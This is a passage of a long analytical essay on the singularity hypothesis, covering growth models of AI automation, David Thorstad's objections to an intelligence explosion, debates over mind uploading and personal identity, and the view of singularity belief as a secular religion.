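Davidson and his co-authors assume an elasticity of exactly 1 for both the 13 per cent threshold and the six-year simulation. Under that assumption, AI labour keeps its influence on output however abundant it becomes. They acknowledge that this rules out the weak links Jones describes, which they think are important. With an elasticity below 1, AI labour's influence fades as it becomes more abundant, as in the two-input example, and growth gradually slows.

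Davidson and colleagues find that the explosion survives if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to make up for this fading. The two-input example can be extended to show how. Suppose that AI does a share f of all tasks in unlimited amounts, that people move into the tasks that remain, and that the elasticity is still 0.5. Output, compared with an economy where people do everything, is then

output = 1/(1 − f)²

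If workers move to the remaining tasks, automating half of all tasks raises output fourfold, instead of doubling it as before. Automating 90 per cent raises it a hundredfold, and 99 per cent ten-thousandfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which is Jones's point about needing to automate the vast majority of weak links.

In the formula, growth also depends on how quickly tasks are automated. Output quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves. If each halving takes 20 years, the economy grows by about 7 per cent a year, and if each takes five years, it grows by about 32 per cent. Halving at a steady pace therefore gives exponential growth at a constant rate, much as Aghion, Jones and Jones found in 2017. For the growth rate to keep rising, each halving has to come sooner than the last. If people kept even 1 per cent of tasks for ever, output would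 level off, although only after rising ten-thousandfold.

Some theoretical work supports the expectation that the human share will keep shrinking. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do all work, however expensively, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches a singularity even though capital and labour complement each other at any given moment, because accumulating data makes machines good enough to replace people in one task after another. Neither argument includes a timescale, so the sceptics can accept both and still expect the process to take a century.

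### What would tell the two sides apart

Neither spectacular progress in AI nor huge spending on data centres would settle the matter. Both sides can accept that machines may soon do all software research, and investors might be building for demand that never comes.

A better sign would be how AI's share of income changes as its price falls. In the two-input example, that share collapses if substitution is poor and grows if it is good. Computing has so far looked more like a weak-links case. It has become vastly cheaper since 1985, yet information technology still accounts for less than about 5 per cent of American output. If AI's share kept rising for years while its price collapsed, that would be strong evidence against Jones's view.

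It would also help to know how fast the number of tasks left to humans is shrinking, in research and in the rest of the economy. If each halving took at least as long as the last, the six-year simulation would look badly wrong. Economists do not yet have a reliable count, partly because people keep inventing new tasks.

The Stanford group publishes a measure that is close to a direct test. It traces a dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain and calculates how the money is divided between the owners of capital and workers. If all of it went to capital, machines would be making more machines with no human labour, which is the loop that models of explosive growth depend on. In July 2026 capital's share was flat or slightly falling. A rise alone would not be proof, because higher profit margins at chip companies would also increase capital's share.

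## Why some philosophers doubt it

Most economists who doubt the hypothesis doubt that cheap AI labour would make the whole economy grow explosively. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts an earlier step in the argument. He thinks nobody has given good reason to believe that machine intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate. Other philosophers ask whether intelligence is the kind of thing that can grow a thousandfold, and whether people who hope to merge with machines would survive the merger.

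### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three parts, following an anthology that Amnon Eden and colleagues edited in 2012. The first is a quantity, which in his version is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. The second is the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate. The third is the claim that the growth will last until it causes a break in human history, after which our fate depends mainly on how we deal with these machines.

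Together, the second and third parts demand a lot. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, for example, have in mind a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same rise would take twenty years, which Thorstad still considers too slow for an explosion. He says most advocates therefore assume something faster than exponential growth, and they need it to continue across the whole range.

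Thorstad grants a good deal for the sake of argument, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He told Haimes in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast episode recorded in October 2025, that he began the work around 2021. That was before ChatGPT, but he had already granted that machines might come close to us, so their later progress does not by itself refute him.

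### An extraordinary claim

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before we look at the evidence, need extraordinary evidence. It would then not be enough to show that an intelligence explosion is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it.

How much this matters depends on the starting probability. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A person who began at 1 per cent should move to about 9 per cent, and a person who began at 10 per cent should move to about 53 per cent. The two could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

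Thorstad thinks the starting probability should be low, though he does not calculate it, because fast growth usually levels off. He gives world population as an example. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, starts instead from the long-run growth of the world economy, which some studies find has been roughly hyperbolic. The commenter sees nothing extraordinary in that pattern continuing. This argument is shaky because the link between prosperity and population that drove the pattern broke in the twentieth century.

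But Thorstad's low starting point also has a weakness, since it depends partly on his choice of a very demanding version of the hypothesis. Someone who claims only that AI will compress a decade of research into a year is claiming much less and should not have to start from the same low figure.

Many AI researchers do not seem to find even fast growth especially far-fetched. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Answers to such questions have stayed fairly stable across surveys. These surveys measure opinion, and building AI systems does not make anyone an expert on growth, but the results fit poorly with Thorstad's view that the hypothesis is false and that this should be uncontroversial.

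### Harder ideas, slow parts and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves and would remain if machines did the research.

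He is probably right about that, but in the research equation progress can still speed up if research labour grows fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each extra 1 per cent of cumulative research changes the growth rate by (r* − 1) per cent, where r* measures the returns to research. After cumulative research has doubled, growth is about 15 per cent faster if r* is 1.2 and about 13 per cent slower if r* is 0.8.

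Thorstad next points to bottlenecks, in software as well as in the economy. If programmers eliminate nine tenths of a program's running time but cannot speed up the rest, the program can never run more than ten times as fast as before. AI research also depends on mines, factories and power stations, and he does not expect all of them to suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

His example still allows a large speedup, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can stand in for human researchers, we should expect something like a century of progress in a decade, even if AI never improves itself, the supply of computing power stops growing and efficiency gains slow down. That is a tenfold speedup, the most that the program with one slow tenth allows. If the slow part were half of the work, the pace of progress could at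 most double.

His fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce a lot of heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better software could bring extremely fast progress without more chips. Thorstad suspects that software may also be near its limits, because people have worked on search methods and neural networks for so long. This is one of his weaker points. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade. A method close to its limits would not normally improve so fast, although we can't tell from past gains how much room is left.

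### When more computing buys less intelligence

Thorstad's last and most distinctive reason is that exponential improvement in computers need not mean exponential improvement in their intelligence. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, the computing power people used had grown exponentially, but results had improved only at a steady pace.

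Thorstad's second example is the growth in transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He asks anyone who does say so to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why that kind of intelligence would give a machine the powers they predict.

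He concludes that if intelligence rises more slowly than the resources behind it, those resources would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. This does not follow in general. The table shows how long intelligence would take to rise from 1 to 1,000 under three assumptions. The last column uses a tenfold annual rise, which is Genewein and colleagues' estimate for computing power, counting better chips, higher spending and better algorithms.

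| Intelligence rises with | If resources double every year | If resources grow tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| resources, in proportion | 10 years | 3 years |
| the square root of resources | 20 years | 6 years |
| the number of times resources double | about 1,000 years | about 300 years |

If intelligence grows as the square root of resources, quadrupling resources only doubles intelligence, but exponential growth in resources still produces exponential growth in intelligence, at half the rate. Thorstad's argument depends on the relationship in the bottom row, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount to intelligence.

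His examples fit the bottom row, but only on the scales that people happened to use. Steady progress in Elo points is also exponential progress in the odds of winning, and we can't tell from chess which of the two better reflects intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that progress on many tests had recently sped up. This only modestly supports an explosion, because most tests have a maximum score and cannot measure growth over many orders of magnitude.

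The laws that describe how language models improve with size do not settle the question either. Under a well-known law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, ten times as much computing power reduces a model's error in predicting text by about 11 per cent. Thorstad points out that improvement under such a law is much less than proportional. But nobody knows how much a given fall in that error adds to a system's ability to do research, which might improve much faster or much more slowly than the error falls.

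### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad uses these reasons against the two best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis. Chalmers (2010) holds that a more intelligent designer is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and he supports this by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from an unusually easy period, and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Turing's computers also could not design anything, so they were not a step in a chain of machines that design better machines.

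These points rebut the Turing example. The thesis itself remains unproven but not refuted, and Chalmers needs it to hold for only one kind of system.

Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy progress into three groups. Some, such as training on a bigger library, are plausible improvements that would soon run out. Others restate the hope, for instance that a single clever insight might turn a program into a superintelligence. The third is a reading of history that Bostrom's hyperbolic model depends on, in which systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort, so the same effort produced a larger gain each time. Thorstad replies, citing Bloom, that the research effort behind each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware.

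The first half of that reply is much weaker than it looks. Bostrom measures difficulty by the effort needed to gain one more unit, and chip density rose roughly two-millionfold over the same period. The effort needed to add each transistor to a chip therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, which is close to what his model requires. If intelligence had grown as fast as chip density, his model would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's case against Bostrom depends almost entirely on the claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware improves, and that claim depends on how we measure intelligence.

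### How long the growth has to last

Another commenter on *Summary* asked why growth had to be sustained, since a few days of explosion might be enough for people to lose control. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly like falling into a black hole. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that people would already have lost control once machines became more intelligent than them, however long growth continued.

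In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) base their defence of the hypothesis on a distinction between a strong version and a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position in its abstract, which calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do, in ways that matter for safety.

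Thorstad told Haimes that people who add the word "weak" are backpedalling. He overstated the case by saying that until very recently everybody agreed that the singularity meant accelerating growth and a break in history. He acknowledges in his own paper that people have understood the term in different ways, and Vinge's definition requires only that our models of the future stop working. But he is right that a weaker claim needs its own evidence and will not support all the same conclusions. If AI improves more slowly, rivals and governments have more time to react. Anyone who still fears that it will destroy humanity must explain how one system could get ahead of them all, and how it could do so much damage without vastly superhuman powers.

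Recent writers accept much of what Thorstad says about limits but draw a more open conclusion. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. But they add that AI has only just begun to automate AI research, so nobody knows where on their S-shaped curve the slowdown would start. Thorstad would be right if the curve flattened at twice human ability, but not if it flattened at a million times human ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes persistence in its definition of an explosion, so a temporary rise in the growth rate does not count.

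Ord has worked out that a series of improvements reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. In one of his examples, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability but takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first round. If the first round takes a year, capability becomes infinite after about 101 years, even though every gain is smaller than the last. Two days before that date, the total gain would still be below 1,000.

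A mathematical singularity is still possible if new ideas get harder to find, but not if every round of improvement takes at least some fixed amount of time. This minimum time gives sceptics a firmer argument than the growing difficulty of finding ideas, although it does not rule out an enormous finite rise.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Some critics think the hypothesis fails regardless of growth rates, because there is no single thing called intelligence that could grow. François Chollet, who then worked on machine learning at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence always suits a particular body and environment. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor. He also argued that people owe most of their problem-solving ability to the tools, books and institutions around them, so a better brain or program would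 not by itself start a runaway process.

Kurzweil often treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says this measure has obvious weaknesses, but agrees with him that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. Researchers have proposed better measures, but these do not make an intelligence explosion any easier to describe. In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Thorstad suggests this as one possible measure, perhaps using Chollet's ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Leading AI models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, and a system that already learns a new task from two or three examples cannot learn it from a thousandth as many.

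Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, a system's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. This average has a maximum, so if people already score more than a thousandth of it, no machine could score a thousand times as high. In that case, a machine near the maximum could still be harmful, but "a thousand times more intelligent" would be the wrong way to describe it.

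Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection but doesn't rely on it, because he thinks Chalmers answered it well. If scores on a hundred reasoning tests all rose at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond human level, telling people that this is not really intelligence would not reassure them much.

A more direct reply is that the argument depends only on research ability, as in the research equation. A commenter on *Summary* concedes that an explosion of research labour doesn't prove machines would be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but thinks orders of magnitude more research would have much the same practical effect.

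Research ability is easier to observe than intelligence, but it may not be a single quantity either. In an online exchange about *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reader objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two different people. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer whose employer can duplicate her. Each new hire from outside would tend to be less able than the last, whereas every copy would be as good as Ava and could retrain in a new field. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought a company staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots.

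Their disagreement can be expressed in the same equation. Suppose that research labour rises as effective computing power to the power γ. Growth is then hyperbolic if γλ is greater than β, where λ accounts for duplicated work and β for the rising difficulty of ideas. Kirk-Giannini is confident that γ is about 1. If λ/β were 1.5, an explosion would require γ above about 0.67. With γ at 0.5, doubling effective computing power would add only about 41 per cent more research labour, and growth would slow down. Experiments could estimate γ, for instance by measuring how much a thousand copies of an AI researcher achieve compared with ten.

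### Machines that answer without understanding

An older objection is that machines cannot really think. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote his answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* recounts that he was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands.

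Chalmers's reply that only behaviour matters for an intelligence explosion also applies here. If the man could produce better chip designs by following his rule book, the chips would work even if he didn't understand the designs.

Hubert Dreyfus doubted that machines would perform well. He argued that everyday skill depends on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules, and he accused AI researchers of a "first step fallacy". *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates the fallacy with a monkey that gets a little closer to the moon by climbing a tree. This is a sensible warning about extrapolating from early progress, much like Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, but we can't use it to identify in advance which methods will fall short. Modern systems also learn from examples, so programmers no longer have to write the rules down.

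### Whether the person would survive

Searle's question matters much more to people who hope to become machines. An uploaded mind that behaved perfectly but felt nothing would be no use to the person who had paid for it. Susan Schneider takes this risk seriously, but she warns against enhancing the brain too far for a different reason. In a passage that Fortune quotes, she writes that even if microchips could replace the conscious parts of a brain without ending experience, the person who remains after too many changes "may not even be you".

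Many enthusiasts think that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in a computer as a song survives in a new recording. Schneider's main objection, in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, is that patterns can be copied. If a machine scanned your brain without harming it and started two digital versions, all three would have your pattern but go on to live different lives, so they could not all be the same person. Having the right pattern is therefore not enough, and she thinks survival also requires a continuous path through space and time, in which case scanning and uploading would create somebody new.

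Chalmers takes the problem of copies seriously, so he prefers a slower method. In a thought experiment, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. Dave has stayed awake and behaved normally throughout, and it is hard to believe that he died in, say, the 43rd month. If no single month killed him, he has survived. The process is continuous and never produces a second Dave, so it avoids Schneider's objection about copies.

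The circuits would also have to preserve experience. Chalmers argues that if Dave's experience faded as the neurons disappeared, at some stage he would be half conscious and still sincerely insist that nothing had changed, because the circuits would make him say whatever his neurons would have. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own mind. The argument is reasonable but not a proof, since people with some kinds of brain damage are badly wrong about what they can see or feel.

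Small steps can also mislead. If surgeons changed 1 per cent of Dave's memories and character into Napoleon's every month, no single month would seem fatal, but most of us would say that Dave was gone by the end. Chalmers's case is stronger because Dave's mind stays the same while the material changes. Radical enhancement changes the mind, so his argument does not rebut Schneider's warning about it. Kurzweil would say that people have always grown in this way, and a woman of fifty is very different from the child she once was. Neither philosopher can settle by argument about neurons whether a millionfold expansion of the mind would be more like growing up or more like turning into Napoleon.

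Chalmers and Schneider disagree mainly about what it takes for a person to survive. Chalmers assumes that the material of a brain does not matter as long as its organization and its stream of experience continue. Schneider assumes that a mind can change only so much and still belong to the same person. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that the question of whether a person survives either kind of change could lack a deep answer. He held that what matters is how strongly a later mind is connected to an earlier one by memory, character and intention, and that this comes in degrees. An enhanced person might then have partly survived, an outcome between the full survival most enthusiasts hope for and the death Schneider fears.

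Thorstad points out that some people have to decide whether to have their brains preserved before philosophers settle whether an upload would be the same person. Companies already offer preservation in the hope that a later technology can revive or upload the brain. People who think living tissue preserves better may be tempted to have the procedure while they are still alive, although it would kill them. The longer the technology takes to arrive, the more likely it is that the preservation fails or the company goes out of business. Someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that uploading arrives in time, and a 50 per cent chance that the upload would be them, has a 10 per cent chance of waking up by those estimates.

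## The reading of the belief as a secular religion

People who have their brains preserved in the hope of a second life want something that Christians call resurrection. Several scholars take the comparison much further and think belief in the singularity works as a religion for people who mostly reject God, because it explains what is wrong with the world and promises a rescue from it. These scholars do not all mean the same thing by "religion", and much of the argument over whether they are right depends on how the word is defined.

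### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Scholars use the word "apocalypse" for a text that foretells how God will end the present world and replace it with a better one. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) compared early Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular books about robots and AI. He found that both groups of authors feel out of place in the present world, long for a perfect new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) develops the comparison, mostly using books by Moravec and Kurzweil.

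| | Early apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupt present | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| The sudden break | God defeats evil, soon and according to his plan | Technological evolution leads to a singularity, soon and inevitably |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robotic or virtual bodies for uploaded minds |
| The perfected world | An eternal kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and eventually a universe that thinks |
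| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them so closely that they live again |

Few of these writers believe in God, but Geraci thinks evolution takes God's place in their story because it leads to a good end that people cannot prevent. The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil very well, but it is weaker for some others on Geraci's list, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

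It is harder to show that the pattern came from Christianity. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying the early Christians, but he thinks we can see how the wish for it grew out of their tradition. But people who feared death and had fast computers might have reached the same idea without drawing on the Book of Revelation.

Geraci's best evidence is the contrast with Japan. In Shinto, the country's native religion, trees, rocks and some manmade objects have sacred power, and Shinto priests often performed rites for the first industrial robots in Japanese factories. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. Robots could therefore have a place in the sacred order without anyone leaving their body or the world ending. This supports the view that religious background affects what people hope for from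 machines, but one country is a small sample, and Geraci calls such research a tentative first step.

Geraci takes his definition of religion from the historian David Chidester, who describes it as the way people work out what it means to be human by comparing themselves with what is above and below them. This definition does not require a god. Chidester also writes of "authentic fakes", fraudulent practices that still serve real religious purposes, such as giving people a community and a sense of transcendence. Geraci counts the apocalyptic strand of transhumanism among these. It clearly qualifies as religion by Chidester's definition, but so might much science fiction and the philosophy of animal rights.

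In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) sees the same dream in the intellectual successors of Moravec and Kurzweil, who believe that the world is broken, that the body is bound to die, and that technology will fix both.

### Belief on faith

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician who works on AI, and his co-authors Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a different charge in 2012, focusing less on what believers hope for than on why they believe it. They compared an intelligence explosion to the miracles of Christianity, because both are weighty events that nobody has seen and that are distant in time. Philosophers have long asked what could justify belief in such miracles, and their answers include a deductive argument from secure premises and good empirical evidence. Bringsjord and his co-authors found neither for the intelligence explosion and concluded that people who expect it are fideists,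 who believe on faith. They did not claim that it will never happen.

They applied this to Chalmers's argument and said his first premise, that there will be human-level AI, was uncertain because the human mind might be able to do things that no ordinary computer can. They also held that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for new technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He granted that some of them may be "somewhat fideistic" but did not mind, since entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less.

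Vinge has the stronger argument here. Most reasonable beliefs about the future fall somewhere between proof and faith. Someone who puts the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 60 per cent, and would lower the figure if progress stalled, is making an ordinary uncertain forecast. The charge applies much better to someone who is sure of the year. The evidence has also changed since 2012, when Bringsjord and his co-authors proposed as a milestone a machine that could write a program when given a simple function in mathematical notation. Today's language models do this routinely.

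Even if the charge were right, it would not make the belief a religion. The three authors themselves note that Descartes, Leibniz and the theologian William Paley had little patience with fideism and thought they had good arguments for God's existence.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a historical argument. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space. Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong that tries to reason better about large questions. Longtermists think that improving the far future is one of our most important moral tasks. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents their paper as an explanation of how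 AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

The genealogy begins with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, an outspoken eugenicist, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Torres and Gebru argue that eugenic attitudes passed from transhumanism into the later movements, which had many members and much of their vision in common, and then into the AI companies. The later links are easier to document. For example, Religion News Service reports that many of Anthropic's founders had ties to effective altruism and that some of the company's early money came from people associated with the movement.

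Torres calls the bundle a secular religion, partly because it promises immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven built in outer space, and partly because, in Torres's account, it gave its atheist founders the meaning and hope that religion had once supplied. This reading also reflects Torres's own experience of growing up evangelical and losing that faith, after which, Torres has said, transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole".

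In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres separates the belief that digital beings will replace us from the belief that they should. Torres says that just about everyone in Silicon Valley holds the first and that many hold the second. The evidence is mostly quotations from famous people. In one, Jaron Lanier describes a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their child when they ought to be committed to the AI of the future. If they meant it, they were giving up parenthood for a belief, as many monks do, but nobody knows how common the view is.

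The strongest reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue from shared premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon get very strange. But Republicans and Democrats also share premises that a medieval peasant would notice, about voting and equal laws, and we do not conclude that they belong to one party. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

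Brennan also sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for purpose in improving this world, as humanists have openly done since at least 1933. This is a good objection, because if seeking meaning together were enough to make a religion, most political parties would be religions. Brennan does concede some resemblance between the feuding camps, and told Religion News Service that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

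### Worship, and talk that sounds like it

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, defines religion broadly in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an essay adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*. He regards religion as a set of patterns that people evolved to handle their anxieties about life, death and the future. By this definition, anything that handles those anxieties in the same way is a religion, including belief in a machine that will one day be all-powerful.

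His clearest case would satisfy a much stricter definition. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, registered a church called Way of the Future with the American tax authorities. Its stated focus was the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on AI. He told *Wired* in 2017 that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. In November 2023 he announced a revival that, by his own count, a "couple thousand people" were joining.

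Epstein's other main case is far weaker. A LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that tortures anyone who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. Epstein calls this AI hell and considers it larger and more influential than Levandowski's church. Yudkowsky eventually banned the topic, saying it had done some readers real psychological damage. But people can be frightened by an idea without forming a congregation around it, and Epstein acknowledges that many who discuss such ideas may not be serious.

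It is also easy to read too much into the language of industry leaders. Musk has spoken of a "digital god" and Altman of "magic intelligence in the sky". National Catholic Reporter's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* collects such remarks and finds them increasingly common. Yet one of its examples is a prediction that religion will be in trouble once we create beings that think for themselves, which does not express religious faith. Nor do physicists express religious faith when they call the Higgs boson the God particle. Kurzweil's case is different, since he described his work as a spiritual quest and wrote in 2005 that we need a new religion.

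People also use religious words as insults. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen accused those who warn of extinction of running "an apocalypse cult", and they would say much the same of him.

A few people openly combine the singularity with an established religion. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the coming singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) says that the singularity is compatible with religious views but is not itself a religion.

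### Spirits in the software and workers in the pews

The sociologist Stef Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley about 25 years ago and interviewed about 40 people who worked on advanced computing. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, published in June 2026, he describes two different attitudes among them. Some expected technology to save them. One programmer told him that everybody who wanted to become a god would become one. Others felt that they had lost control of their software and that it seemed to have a spirit of its own. A designer predicted that people would deal with AI systems as their ancestors had dealt with spirits, by talking and bargaining with them.

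Aupers explains the second attitude with the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's theory that magic grows where people depend on something they can neither understand nor control. Aupers found plenty of animism in California, which is hard to reconcile with Geraci's contrast between an apocalyptic West and an animist Japan.

He admits that the evidence is anecdotal and that, by the usual standards of his field, "AI animism" is not a religion, because it has no long tradition, institutions or settled doctrine. He responds that those standards may be out of date and that scholars need new ones. New standards may be sensible for research, but they also make it much easier to call AI animism a religion.

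Some technology workers have turned to older religions. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026), a summary of reporting in the San Francisco Standard, describes a Catholic discussion society whose events grew from 40 people to more than 600. The pastor of Epic Church in San Francisco says that attendance is more than 30 per cent higher than before the pandemic and that most newcomers found the church through ChatGPT. In late March, Anthropic invited about 20 Christian theologians, academics and investors to a two-day meeting on God and AI. Geraci told the Standard that people are going back to church to learn how to tell the human from the machine.

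The city's Christian population is about the same size as it was ten years ago, so this may be a change in who goes to church, or in who admits to going. If belief in the singularity did everything a religion does, these workers would have less reason to go to church, but it is unclear how many of them ever believed in it.

### How far the likeness holds

The most common reply is that the singularity has a natural mechanism. Advances in chips, code and research are supposed to bring it about, and no higher power will step in if they stop. This is a real difference from Christianity, in which resurrection comes from God and people could not engineer it. Geraci and Robinson note that Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar of religion and science, found the advocates of a posthuman future at odds with most of what Christianity promises, and that Hava Tirosh-Samuelson has criticized them from a Jewish perspective.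 But the reply does little to rebut Epstein, because a hope can comfort people whatever they think will fulfil it.

Defenders also say that a dated forecast is unlike a dogma because it can fail, but religious predictions with dates have failed too. Tens of thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many gave up, while others reinterpreted the date and went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. The comparison with dogma depends on how people respond to bad news, and believers in the singularity have responded differently. Yudkowsky abandoned the hope on which he had founded an institute, while Kurzweil has changed much of his reasoning about software but kept both of his dates.

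Fear of the singularity does not fit easily into Geraci's pattern. Torres sees a resemblance between talk of AI doom and the last judgement, but the ancient apocalypses were written to console the suffering faithful with the promise that God would win and they would be safe. Yudkowsky offers no such comfort, since in his forecast those who gave warning die with everyone else.

The strongest objection to this reading is that Christian motifs appear almost everywhere in Western thought. ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from a later book by Geraci, traces the salvation promised by science and technology to Christian theology. If that is right, cancer research has the same ancestry, yet nobody calls it a religion. Nils Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, applies to Silicon Valley a phrase associated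 with the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who argued that modern movements try to bring history's final verdict into the present world and carry it out themselves. Voegelin had Marxism and fascism in mind. A description that fits Marxism, fascism and Silicon Valley identifies a recurring kind of political hope, which need not be a religion.

Gilman's essay introduces his September 2026 conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who rejects predictions that AI will bring either heaven or hell. Kelly thinks there is something to the old joke about "the rapture of the nerds", since people say that AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with nothing in between. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to get slightly and unevenly better while each improvement creates new problems. He said paradise would bore him. Kelly is religious and dates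 his faith to an Easter morning in Jerusalem, so he objects to expecting a new product to bring about the end that religion foretells, not to religion itself.

He also argues that people can recognize a singularity only afterwards. Language was one, and its early speakers did not know it was happening. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before takeoff, so a singularity will always seem about to happen. This is correct for exponential growth but not for hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a specific date. His "nothing in between" is unfair to Altman, whose version of the singularity includes ordinary activities such as swimming in lakes.

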